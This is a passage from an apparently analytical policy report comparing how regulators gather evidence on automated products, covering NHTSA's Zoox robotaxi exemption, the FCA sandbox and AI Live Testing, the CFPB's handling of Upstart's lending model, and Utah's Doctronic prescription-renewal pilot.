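In its March notice, NHTSA said it might change the operating terms of an exemption by letter and would publish the letters, but it did not promise to ask for comments before each change. The main evidence for a wider authorization will probably be the reports that Zoox files under the narrower one. Zoox began charging passengers in Las Vegas in August 2026. As with any pilot, revenue lowers the cost of continuing to test a doubtful product. Fares from about a hundred vehicles are trivial for a company that Amazon bought for $1.2 billion, but they might become significant with 5,000 vehicles.

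### Turning good driving into a test

NHTSA wants to fill the gap in the standards with tests of "behavioral competencies," things a car must be able to do in traffic, such as stopping for a school bus. It plans to ask the public and the industry how to assess automated driving, then identify the competencies and write objective, practicable and repeatable tests for them. It also intends to find measures that predict safety and track it once the cars are on the road. Morrison hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

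Such a test is harder to write than a brake test. NHTSA could park a school bus on a track with its lights flashing and its stop arm out, and require the car to stop. But the Waymo car in Austin that drove past a school bus after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer would have passed this test, because it had stopped first. A useful test would have to continue until the bus pulled in its stop arm, and include the remote staff.

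A test also needs enough runs. A car that passes 30 runs without a mistake could still fail one time in ten. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 encounters would take 3,000 clean runs, which would be slow on a track. Simulation is much faster, but NHTSA would have to trust the simulators, and the companies currently build most of them.

Companies can also tune their software to a test they know in advance. Surprise tests would prevent this, but manufacturers could not then be certain beforehand that their cars complied, and Morrison wants a standard to give them that certainty. A compromise would be to publish the range of speeds, positions and lighting that a test may use and let the tester choose within it, so that a car would have to cope with the whole range.

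Once a test exists, NHTSA could run it without relying on company data. But it could not buy a Zoox vehicle from a dealer, because the exemption bars the company from selling its vehicles to the public. Zoox would have to provide one, and would know which vehicle NHTSA would test. NHTSA would need the right to pick a vehicle from the working fleet and test it with the software the vehicle was running that day.

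### The A2SCEND consortium

NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million consortium called A2SCEND (often written ASCEND) on the same day as the exemption. NHTSA's partner is SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, an affiliate of the engineering body whose definitions of automated driving are widely used. The consortium is meant to bring experts together to gather data and speed up development of the first performance standards for automated vehicles. Its budget is about $1.7 million a year, less than the $2.4 million of staff time that companies spend each year on federal crash reports.

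NHTSA's announcement does not specify who may join or who will supply the data. The best guide to how A2SCEND might work is an older program at the same organization, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC). *Who We Are* describes AVSC's members as engineering and technology companies that agree on best practices, which are meant to lead eventually to formal standards. AVSC announced in November 2023 that Zoox had joined. AI Online reported that AVSC has also published a framework for linking behavioral competencies to particular driving scenarios, which manufacturers can use as evidence in their safety cases. If A2SCEND starts from that framework, it will be using a list that companies agreed on among themselves. It could also admit universities, insurers and safety groups from the beginning.

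For anything A2SCEND produces to become binding, NHTSA would have to propose a standard, publish its reasons, answer public comments and issue a final rule, which companies could challenge in court. But the consortium's work would have an advantage over alternatives. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 generally directs federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies where practical, and outside critics would find it hard to propose a rival test without comparable data.

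NHTSA wants a single national standard to replace what it calls a "patchwork" of rules. A federal vehicle standard overrides a different state standard on the same aspect of performance, so if the national test is weak, California might not be able to require a harder one.

### Safety cases in Congress

Congress could require evidence about driving before NHTSA develops a test. The *SELF DRIVE Act*, a 2026 U.S. House bill from Representative Latta, would require companies to have a safety case for their automated driving systems and would set up a national repository of safety data. The repository would be most useful if it included mileage, which federal crash reports leave out.

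The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objects that companies would not routinely have to submit their safety cases. This is a serious weakness. A company might write a better safety case if it knew that NHTSA could ask for it, but NHTSA would first need a reason to ask, such as the tip that California received about Cruise. California now requires every applicant to submit at least a description of its safety case.

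Part of the industry has favored a more demanding approach. ITS America is a transportation technology association whose members include companies and public agencies. Its *AV Policy Framework* (2025) asks the Department of Transportation to develop a consistent approach to "required Safety Cases," with common criteria and measures. The framework predates the bill, so it does not directly answer the Center's objection. Common criteria would make it easier to compare companies' safety cases, but this would help NHTSA only if it received the safety cases. Companies are reasonably concerned about trade secrets, but NHTSA already handles confidential material, as it did with Zoox's application.

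A separate House draft, the BUILD 250 Act of May 2026, covers commercial vehicles such as trucks and is more specific. According to Baker Donelson, manufacturers would have to show that an automated vehicle is at least as safe as a comparable one with a human driver. They would also have to explain how they tested it, how they monitor it in use, and how it recognizes the limits of the conditions it was designed for. The test that Zoox had to pass did not include this comparison with a human driver. But by August 2026, efforts in Congress to write a national framework appeared to have stalled.

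### Does early company data become the baseline?

Critics of evidence produced by companies fear that the first firms to operate will define what counts as safe. The firms could do so at several points between the Zoox exemption and a national standard.

| Step | What has happened | What critics could fear |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to record | NHTSA set the monthly reports that Zoox must file | Events outside those categories never reach the people who write the standard |
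| Gathering data | NHTSA announced A2SCEND, without naming its members or data sources | Companies contribute only their more favorable records |
| Choosing the competencies | NHTSA plans to ask for comments | Situations that current cars handle badly drop off the list |
| Setting the pass mark | Nothing yet | NHTSA sets it at a level that existing fleets already reach |

According to Baker Donelson, NHTSA required reports from Zoox under the exemption expressly to collect data for a national standard. Using the reports this way is sensible, since a standard written without any evidence from real robotaxis would probably be worse. But the exemption's restrictions will leave gaps in the evidence. For example, Zoox is not allowed to operate in adverse weather, so its reports will contain almost nothing about heavy rain or snow.

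The fear about the pass mark has a precedent in California, where the DMV based its 50,000-mile minimum on the records of existing permit holders. NHTSA has not yet done anything comparable.

A pass mark based on company data could be stricter or looser than one based on human drivers, depending on the competency. Waymo's cars run into the back of other vehicles far less often than human drivers do, so a standard for rear-end crashes based on Waymo's record would be much stricter. But suppose robotaxis illegally passed a stopped school bus once in 500 encounters and careful human drivers did so once in 2,000. A pass mark based on the robotaxis would then be four times looser. NHTSA could avoid setting too loose a standard by measuring both groups for each competency and using the stricter figure, but it would need data on human drivers that robotaxi companies do not have.

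NHTSA may end up giving Zoox's own record more weight than it intends because of timing. The exemption expires on July 31, 2028, almost six months before the end of the presidential term in which Morrison hopes to finish the standard. If the standard is not ready when the exemption expires and Zoox still needs one, NHTSA will have to decide whether to renew it without a national driving test for the vehicles to pass.

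## Financial sandboxes: the British program and Upstart's lending model

NHTSA hopes to learn from Zoox's limited service before it writes a driving standard. Financial regulators built permanent programs around the same idea a decade earlier. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened a regulatory sandbox to applications in May 2016. More than 50 countries have since set up their own, according to *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) by the law professor Hilary Allen.

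The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a different approach with Upstart, whose software approves and prices personal loans. In 2017 the Bureau told Upstart that it had no plans to take action against the company under a major antidiscrimination law, and Upstart agreed to send the Bureau its test results. In 2020 a civil rights group and a borrowers' group persuaded Upstart to let an outside law firm run its own tests.

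### How a firm gets through the British sandbox

A firm applying to the British sandbox designs its own test. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* require a well-developed plan with clear objectives, parameters and success criteria, as well as safeguards for customers. The firm must also have done some testing already.

The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* sets out the steps. The sandbox team takes two or three weeks to decide whether an application can go forward, and a panel of senior officials then considers it for another 8 to 12 weeks. A firm that is accepted spends about four weeks preparing the test with an FCA case officer. If the firm lacks a license that the product needs, it applies for a restricted authorization, which covers only the agreed test. Testing usually lasts about six months. The firm reports the results within three months of finishing and can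 then apply to remove the restrictions.

The firm proposes the measure, runs the test, keeps the record and writes the analysis. The FCA can ask for changes to the plan and must agree to it before testing starts, which makes it harder for the firm to pick a more flattering measure afterwards. The FCA also monitors the test closely.

The FCA publishes the names of the firms it accepts but keeps their proposals confidential, sharing them outside the agency only with the firm's consent or when the law requires it. The FCA's published steps for the sandbox do not include releasing the final report, so the public can find out that a firm entered the sandbox but not necessarily whether its test went well. Oostrom found that most of the sponsorship effect in drug trials arose when companies left unfavorable results unpublished.

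Some of the first tests involved automated financial advice. According to CMS Law-Now's *FCA regulatory sandbox*, qualified human advisers often checked the software's output, and firms could adjust their algorithms in response. One firm's customers received an automatic report on which products suited them, with a warning not to act on it until a second message arrived. This protected customers, and the FCA could also have used the advisers' corrections to calculate an error rate. But the results are for software and advisers working together, just as the results from California's first 50,000 test miles are for a car with a driver ready to take over.

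### AI Live Testing

The FCA now runs a separate scheme, AI Live Testing, for firms that are ready to use AI with real customers or in their own operations. Towers (2026), who heads the FCA's data science unit, describes it as a structured but flexible space for tests in real-world conditions. The first group of firms joined in October 2025.

Investment International's *FCA selects firms for second cohort to live test AI applications* lists the eight members of the second group: Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Palindrome, UBS and the Scottish Widows arm of Lloyds Banking Group. Their systems range from small language models to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Testing began in April 2026 and should finish by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *FCA selects second cohort for AI Live Testing programme* (2026).

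The main addition to the older sandbox is a technical partner, Advai, a London company that specializes in automated checks of AI systems. It helps firms examine their risk management and plan how to monitor a system once it is live. The partnership gives the FCA access to expertise it might struggle to hire, although Advai both helps the firms and tests their systems.

Several participants are large, established companies that presumably already hold the licenses they need. For them the scheme is more a way to get the regulator's views early than a condition of entering the market. The FCA hopes to use what it learns in its future approach to AI. It promised a report on good and poor practice for later in 2026 (FCA (2026)). *FS25/5* (2025), the FCA's response to 67 comments on the scheme, schedules an evaluation for the first quarter of 2027. The evaluation will be more useful if it describes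 tests that went badly.

### Who benefits from a sandbox

The best-known study of the British sandbox is *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, by Cornelli and other economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. They examined whether firms in the sandbox raised capital more easily, how many survived and how many patents the firms obtained, and concluded that the sandbox helps young financial technology firms raise money and innovate. Goo and Heo (2020) also found that sandboxes helped such firms attract venture capital.

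Cornelli and colleagues offer two explanations for the extra funding. Taking part may give investors better information about a firm and reduce their uncertainty about how regulators will treat it. Or investors may treat admission as a stamp of approval, which would help a firm with a bad product as much as one with a good product. Researchers could separate the explanations by checking whether money arrives when a firm is admitted or after it finishes its test, and whether firms with poor results receive less. The FCA tells firms not to apply if they are looking for an endorsement.

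Allen objects that none of this shows whether sandboxes improve regulation. Funding and patents benefit the firms, but a regulator needs to know whether customers are better off and whether officials have learned to write better rules. Cornelli and colleagues partly agree, cautioning that their results do not prove that sandboxes benefit society overall, since sandboxes often use public money and regulators have other aims, including consumer welfare and financial stability.

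Allen's second objection is that firms volunteer for a sandbox and the regulator picks among them. Firms have little reason to apply if their product already complies with the rules or if they claim the rules don't cover it. A regulator that studies only its sandbox firms will therefore learn little about either group, and the second may pose the worst risks. Allen adds that officials who have chosen and helped a firm may want it to succeed, which makes regulatory capture more likely.

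Evidence from Canada gives her argument some support. Sarro (2025), whose work she cites, found that securities regulators kept using sandbox tools to oversee cryptocurrency trading platforms long after the platforms had nominally left the sandbox. The regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from ordinary securities, or after consumers had suffered serious harm. Sandboxes also require substantial resources. In a 2019 report for a United Nations adviser, almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources needed. The report concluded that regulators could settle most of the questions raised by sandbox tests without a live test, for example through an office that advises new firms.

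Defenders of sandboxes reply that the alternative is slow legislation written without experience of the technology. Ringe (2023), whom Allen quotes at length, points out that the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and that the law would be very hard to revise. A regulator can adjust a sandbox much faster. Ringe also argues that controlled tests can expose risks before a product reaches the whole market, and that firms and officials learn from each other.

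Allen's description of sandboxes as a rollback of consumer protection fits the British program less well than some others. The FCA tells firms on its *Regulatory Sandbox* page that the program is "not regulatory exempt" and that they still need authorization for any regulated activity.

Her point about volunteers is harder to answer, though it matters less when a sandbox reveals a problem. If automated advice steers a sandbox firm's customers into unsuitable products, the regulator learns that this can happen, however unusual the firm. But the regulator learns very little about firms that stayed out if nothing goes wrong. Sandboxes are therefore better at revealing problems than at showing that a technology is safe. Ringe's case for sandboxes is plausible, but neither study of funding tested it.

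### Upstart's no-action letter

Upstart's software uses ordinary credit data and information about an applicant's education and work to predict how likely the person is to default or repay early. The company's partner banks make the loans. By 2017 the platform had produced more than 80,000 loans worth over $1 billion.

The CFPB's letter to Upstart of September 14, 2017, the first under a new program, stated only that the agency's staff had no present intention of recommending action against the company under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. The letter lasted three years, applied only to the model described in Upstart's application and did not endorse that model, as the CFPB stressed when announcing it. Upstart did not need the CFPB's permission to operate, but the agency could have refused the letter and had to base its decision on the company's evidence,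 as it would have with a license.

The evidence for the CFPB's no-action letter to Upstart consisted of the company's own statements and commitments and a confidential compliance plan, according to LexBlog's *CFPB Issues No-Action Letter to Alternative Credit Lending Platform* (2017). In its application, Upstart reported that its model gave a sample of borrowers an average annual rate of 16.7%, while a hypothetical traditional model would have charged them 23.4%, according to *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) by Relman Colfax, the law firm that later monitored Upstart.

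Upstart designed the hypothetical model that it compared with its own, and the sample favored Upstart's model because it included only people who had taken an Upstart loan. Most people who found a cheaper loan elsewhere would have taken that one instead, so they would not have been in the sample. The application also mentioned tests for discrimination, but Upstart gave those results to the Bureau in confidence.

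### The gains published in 2019

In August 2019 the Bureau published highlights of the results that Upstart had sent it over 22 months. Ficklin and Watkins (2019), in *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*, compared Upstart's model with a traditional one that used neither machine learning nor unconventional data:

| Measure | Upstart's model compared with the traditional model |
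|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 27% more |
| Average annual rate on approved loans | 16% lower |
| Approvals, by race, ethnicity and sex | 23–29% more in each group tested |
| Average annual rate, by race, ethnicity and sex | 15–17% lower in each group tested |
| Approvals of people with credit scores of 620 to 660 | About twice as many |
| Approvals of people under 25 | 32% more |
| Approvals of people with incomes under $50,000 | 13% more |

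These figures came from Upstart's own simulations, which Ficklin and Watkins acknowledged the Bureau had not replicated. The Bureau could have tried to replicate them, because Upstart had promised to supply the underlying data on request.

Ficklin and Watkins also reported no disparities for minority, female or older applicants that called for further analysis under the compliance plan. The plan's test was whether Upstart's model produced larger disparities than the traditional one. Upstart could therefore pass even if both models approved Black applicants much less often than white applicants.

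Suppose the traditional model approves 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.80. If Upstart's model approves 27% more people in each group, the rates rise to 63.5% and 50.8%, and the ratio is still 0.80. Since the reported increases ranged from 23% to 29%, the ratio could have ended up no lower than

0.80 × 1.23/1.29 ≈ 0.76

and no higher than

0.80 × 1.29/1.23 ≈ 0.84.

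Upstart's model could therefore have helped every group, as the Bureau reported, and left the gap between them almost unchanged.

### How outsiders got access to the model

The first public challenge came from the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, which entered hypothetical applicants into Upstart's publicly available online quote tool in 26 requests that differed in the applicant's college. In February 2020 it reported that a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would pay $3,499 more over the life of a $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University. A graduate of New Mexico State, which has many Hispanic students, would pay $1,724 more.

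Upstart replied that the requests had spanned two and a half months, during which both its model and the credit report used in the test had changed. It said these changes explained about half of the differences in price. The Center disputed this, but even Upstart's account left the other half unexplained. Upstart also pointed out that the Howard applicant received a better rate than about half of the 26.

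Upstart then told a group of Democratic senators that it sorted about 2,700 colleges into eight tiers, mainly by their students' average admission test scores. More than 95% of historically Black colleges were in the lower half. In their review, published on the website of Senator Warren's office, the senators urged the Bureau to end the no-action letter. Upstart stopped using the test scores and grouped colleges by their graduates' average income instead. It also adjusted the figures so that the average for colleges with mostly minority students equaled the average for other colleges.

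The Bureau gave Upstart a second letter on November 30, 2020, with stricter conditions. The letter required Upstart to report significant model changes in advance, supply technical documents, test for adverse effects on different groups and look into less discriminatory approaches. The next day, Upstart signed a separate agreement with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

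Under the agreement published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), Upstart hired the monitor, so it presumably paid for the work. But the monitor chose the tests, after consulting both sides and reviewing the available data. It brought in an analytics company and a statistician who specializes in discrimination. Upstart promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations for the length of the agreement. The original schedule had eight reports, but the monitor published four, the last in March 2024.

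### What the monitor found

The monitor used data that Upstart supplied on applicants and borrowers. Protecting confidential information made the testing much slower and more laborious than an internal review would have been. Lenders generally do not ask personal loan applicants about their race, so the monitor had to estimate it. Analysts commonly do this from surnames and addresses.

To compare approval rates, it used the adverse impact ratio:

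adverse impact ratio = approval rate for the protected group ÷ approval rate for the comparison group.

It treated a ratio below 0.90 as a disparity large enough to matter, if the disparity was also unlikely to be due to chance. This threshold is stricter than the 0.80 that American employment regulators use as a rule of thumb. The ratio does not adjust for credit history or income, because even a legitimate criterion might have a less discriminatory substitute.

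The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in the first and third quarters of 2021, according to Relman Colfax (2022). Upstart's own figures also showed it below 0.90 in the first quarter of 2022, but the monitor did not replicate them. The ratios for Hispanic and female applicants were always above the threshold. The public reports omit many exact results to protect Upstart's business secrets, so readers cannot tell whether the ratio for Black applicants was 0.89 or much lower.

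The monitor looked only at applicants who would have been eligible for a loan from at least one partner bank if Upstart's model approved them, so the gap came mainly from Upstart's model, not the banks' own rules. Differences in interest rates were too small to cross the monitor's threshold.

The monitor also looked for variables that were useful to the model only because they stood in for a protected characteristic such as race, sex or age, and found no good evidence of any. But machine learning models can combine innocuous variables in ways that reveal such a characteristic, and the monitor's method could not detect those combinations.

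These results concern a later version of the model and compare Black applicants with white applicants, while the Bureau's figures compared one model with another, so the two sets of results do not contradict each other. A low ratio does not prove illegal discrimination. In the monitor's experience, credit models often show a gap for at least one group. National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities* reports that Upstart called the gap an industry-wide problem rooted in decades of racial inequity and said its model was among the fairest on the market.

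### The dispute over a less discriminatory model

Under American law, a lender may be allowed to use a model that disadvantages a protected group if the model serves a legitimate business need. The lender may still be breaking the law if another model would meet that need about as well and do less harm. The monitor therefore searched for alternatives by dropping different combinations of variables and changing the settings that control how the model learns. It focused on two:

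| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of accuracy, in points on Upstart's error measure | 4.8 | 15.3 |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher, and at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
| Predicting who will default | Same as Upstart's model | Misses more defaulters, but wrongly flags fewer good borrowers |

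The profit figures depend on the assumption that Upstart's existing model predicts borrowers' behavior correctly. The monitor doubted this because the model appeared to predict too many defaults. Under either alternative, more people would have taken loans, so Upstart would have earned more in fees, while its partners would have borne the expected loss.

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its software before the analysis was finished. The monitor recommended instead that Upstart apply the same method to future versions. That led to a disagreement over how much accuracy a lender should have to give up.

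Upstart tests a model by dividing past loans into parts, training the model on all but one part and checking its predictions on the part left out. It repeats this for each part and averages the errors. The average would be different with another set of loans, and the monitor put this uncertainty at 10 points either way. The monitor argued that Upstart was willing to use a model that might perform anywhere in that range, so it should also accept an alternative whose average error was no more than 10 points higher.

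Upstart compared the two models directly on the same loans. Suppose its model has errors of 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 points on five sets of loans, and the alternative's error is 5 points higher on each. Upstart's model averages 100, with an uncertainty of about 7, so the alternative's average of 105 falls within the monitor's range. But because the alternative was worse on every set, Upstart would conclude that it really is less accurate, while the monitor would ask whether 5 points makes any practical difference.

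Upstart has the better method for deciding which model is more accurate. The monitor's range also shrinks as the number of test sets grows, and a lender's obligation to adopt a fairer model should not depend on how many times it divides its data. With 15 sets instead of five, the monitor calculated a range of about 5 points, though it thought this was probably too narrow. Model 2 would still have passed, but only by 0.2 points.

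A more serious weakness in Upstart's position is that its engineers had already tuned the existing model to minimize the chosen measure of error, so almost any alternative will do slightly worse. If any reliably measured loss of accuracy rules out an alternative, the company can search diligently and never adopt one. The monitor warned that such a search could become "window-dressing."

The monitor also had some evidence that small losses in performance might not last. In one experiment, an alternative model did 8.9 points worse than a baseline model on loans from the training period, but only 0.4 points worse on newer loans. The monitor treated this result cautiously because it had used some information from the newer loans to design the alternative.

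A better solution would be to agree on an acceptable loss of accuracy before anyone looks for fairer models. Some lenders already do this, and might accept a fairer model if a standard measure of its accuracy falls by no more than 5%, the same decline they would tolerate in an existing model before rebuilding it. Upstart argued that it could not accept such a margin because it depends on outside banks and investors who care a lot about accuracy.

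Neither side persuaded the other. Upstart adopted nearly all the monitor's other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, but declined this one despite its promise in 2020. No regulator was party to the agreement, so none had to settle the question. Upstart offered its own search technique, which it planned to use mainly when the approval ratio fell below 0.80. The monitor did not check how well the technique worked, according to Relman Colfax (2024).

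The monitor and all three parties asked regulators to explain how lenders should look for less discriminatory models and when they should adopt them. In November 2025 the Bureau proposed changes to its fair lending rules. The National Consumer Law Center argued in its *Comments to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025) that the proposal "guts fair lending protections."

### What each arrangement could detect

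| Task | British sandbox | Bureau's 2017 letter | Monitorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the measure | Firm proposes, FCA agrees | Upstart and Bureau staff | Monitor, after consulting the parties |
| Running the test | Firm | Upstart | Monitor, on Upstart's data |
| Keeping the record | Firm, with FCA monitoring | Upstart | Upstart |
| Analyzing it | Firm | Upstart | Monitor |
| Releasing the results | FCA names the firms | Bureau, with Upstart's consent | Monitor, without confidential figures |
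| Paying | Firm for the test, FCA for supervision | Presumably Upstart | Presumably Upstart |

The Bureau's arrangement could show whether Upstart's model did better than older methods, which is useful if the realistic alternative is an ordinary credit score. It was poorly suited to finding a disparity that Upstart's model shared with those methods. Under the second letter, the Bureau received tests for adverse effects and may well have seen the gap that the public learned about from the monitor.

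A sandbox test could also have revealed the gap. If a model approved 50% of one group and 42.5% of another, a ratio of 0.85, the difference would be statistically significant with about 350 applicants from each group. A lender could reach that number well within six months. But the test would reveal the gap only if the test plan called for comparing groups, and the firm writes the first draft of that plan.

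Six months is too short to show whether the model predicts defaults well, because Upstart's loans run for three or five years and most defaults would come later. A regulator that lifted the restrictions after the final report would have to rely on the firm's forecasts or require it to keep reporting for several years.

None of the three arrangements could show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Upstart's model was trained only on people who had received loans, so if it wrongly rejected reliable borrowers, there were no repayment records to correct the error. The monitor's alternative models were trained on the same loans and had the same limitation. The most direct way to find out is to lend small amounts to a random sample of people the model would reject. That would cost the lender money and could leave some borrowers with debts they cannot pay, so it would need close supervision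 and a limit on losses, which a sandbox could provide.

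## Utah's trial of automated prescription renewals

Utah runs a regulatory sandbox for AI that is open to companies in any industry. Its best-known participant is Doctronic, a health technology company whose software has handled prescription renewals since January 2026. A patient answers questions online, and the software decides whether to recommend renewing a clinician's prescription. At first, a physician checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. If the software does well enough, it will send renewals directly and physicians will check only a sample.

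### How Utah waives its rules

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can relax or waive a state rule for one company and one product, but only if the agency that regulates the industry also signs the agreement. The main purpose of these agreements is to gather evidence about whether the rule should change, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The first term lasts up to 12 months, and the office may grant up to two extensions of the same length. It can end an agreement at any time and for any reason.

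Doctronic's contract with Utah is titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), but all the parties signed it in October 2025. The state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to penalize Doctronic for practicing without a license, or the physicians named on the renewals for relying on the software. In return, Doctronic must follow its own safety plan, which is Schedule B of the contract. Patients can still sue. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes the program as the first of its kind.

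Utah can waive only its own rules. Federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### A renewal, step by step

1. The patient creates a free account. Doctronic must disclose that the patient is dealing with AI, how it will use the patient's data and how to complain to the state.
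2. An outside identity service confirms who the patient is.
3. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose, and checks that the name matches.
4. The software looks the patient up in Surescripts, a network of prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a physician.
5. It asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
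6. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines, then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.
7. The pharmacist receives a renewal marked as AI-generated, and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

The contract lists 192 drugs, including blood pressure pills, antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners. The state has since removed two, flecainide (for irregular heartbeats) and butalbital (for headaches). The list has no controlled substances, and the software is not allowed to start a patient on a new drug or change a dose.

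Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to Mondaq's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Even 10,000 renewals would bring in only $40,000, so the pilot's revenue gives Doctronic little reason to keep a doubtful product going. The company has more to gain from permission to operate elsewhere, and has already talked to regulators in Arizona.

### What the 250 cases are

Schedule B sets out three phases of review:

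| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases every quarter |

The contract's threshold is therefore a number of patients, across all drugs together, but other accounts differ. Mondaq reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals of each drug class. The state describes the original rule as 250 prescriptions in total, and says it has since changed the rule so that each group of medications moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the state's approval.

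This change makes the test much stronger. The contract sorts the drugs into nine classes. If 250 error-free cases were spread evenly across them, each class would have about 28, and the true error rate in any one class could be around 10%. With 250 in each class, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.2%. The classes are broad, though. The blood thinners include both aspirin and apixaban, so 250 renewals in that class might include very few for apixaban, the drug for which the state wants extra checks for bleeding.

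Counting prescriptions instead of patients weakens the test somewhat. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that many patients return almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If each patient renewed two drugs, 250 prescriptions would cover only 125 people. A mistake about a patient's medical history could affect both renewals, so the limit for such mistakes would be 2.4%.

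Accounts of phase two also differ. Fierce Healthcare describes it as a review of a 10% sample, whereas the contract requires physicians to review every decision. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) is closer to the contract. It describes a clinician reviewing the prescription soon after the software issues it. If the software made a serious error once in 1,000 renewals on average, physicians who reviewed 1,000 renewals would have a 63% chance of encountering at least one, compared with about 10% if they reviewed only a 10% sample.

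Schedule B also sets no passing thresholds. It lists what Doctronic will measure, including how often physicians agree with the software, but the state will not decide what results are required until it considers whether to advance the pilot. In Henry and Ottaviani's model of licensing, both sides did better when the regulator committed to a standard before the research began.

### The evidence before launch

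Doctronic's proposal relied on *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits by Hayat and colleagues. Its eight authors include Doctronic's two co-founders, Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz. They compared the software with board-certified clinicians and found that its treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of visits and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Experts reviewed the cases with different diagnoses and judged the software's performance superior in 36.1% of them.

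Renewing a prescription differs from treating an urgent-care patient, who usually has a new complaint. A renewal depends on whether a drug that someone has taken for months or years still suits them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) similarly warns that past records matter most in chronic disease, because the right decision depends on changes in kidney function, blood pressure or mood. A study of urgent-care visits could not show whether the software detects such changes.

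The 99.2% agreement on treatment is also less impressive than it looks. In at least 18% of the visits, the software and the clinician agreed on the treatment but not on the diagnosis. That may be reasonable, since many minor illnesses need the same care, but it suggests that agreeing on treatment was fairly easy.

Several medical professionals reviewed Doctronic's plan for the state before the launch, and the state adopted many of their suggestions, including removing some riskier drugs. They could judge whether the plan was sensible, but the software had no record of renewals to examine. A March 2026 analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* pointed to the limited evidence before launch and called for independent evaluation, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

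### The company's monthly reports

Doctronic must send the state a monthly report with the number of renewals that the software accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, any complaints, and excerpts from a random sample of cases.

About three months after the launch, the state had received two reports, which it summarized in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page about the pilot. The state and Doctronic had agreed to narrow the reports to core safety measures for the time being. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

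Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. But a physician had to authorize every request, so this record reflects the combined performance of the software and the physicians.

In later phases, physicians will do less checking, and the state will depend more on reports of harm. Doctronic must report any harm to a patient's health "of which Participant becomes aware." A patient who reacts badly to a renewed drug will probably call their own doctor or go to a hospital, and neither has to tell Doctronic. Ford likewise could not report crashes it had not heard about. The state could learn of more cases by contacting a random sample of patients after each 90-day supply runs out.

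When the software and a physician disagreed, Doctronic analyzed the case and rated its risk on a published scale. It rated every reported case between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk." The scale limits how far Doctronic can skew the ratings, but the company's own staff still apply it.

One piece of evidence came from a third-party red team, a group that deliberately tries to make a system misbehave. The team found potential vulnerabilities that a hostile user might exploit. The state concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely.

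### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. Doctronic's own physicians had judged the cases. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician, for example when the patient needed new lab work. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewing physician endorsed 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the other 9%. Reviewers agreed with 69% of the escalations and thought the other 31% were overly cautious.

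When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician looked at the case. Either the first or the second physician considered the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. If q is the share of disputed renewals that the second physician approved, then

0.91 + 0.09 × q = 0.97, so q ≈ 0.67.

The second physician sided with the software in about two-thirds of the disputes. Asking for a second opinion is sensible, because the first physician may have been too strict. But the second physician reviewed only the cases that had counted against the software, so the result could only go up. Suppose a second physician had also reviewed the renewals that the first one endorsed, and had objected to 5% of them. Both physicians would then have endorsed only

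0.91 × 0.95 ≈ 86%.

The same software could therefore score 86%, 91% or 97%, depending on how the state counts. The state published both the 91% and 97% figures, so readers can see the effect of the second review.

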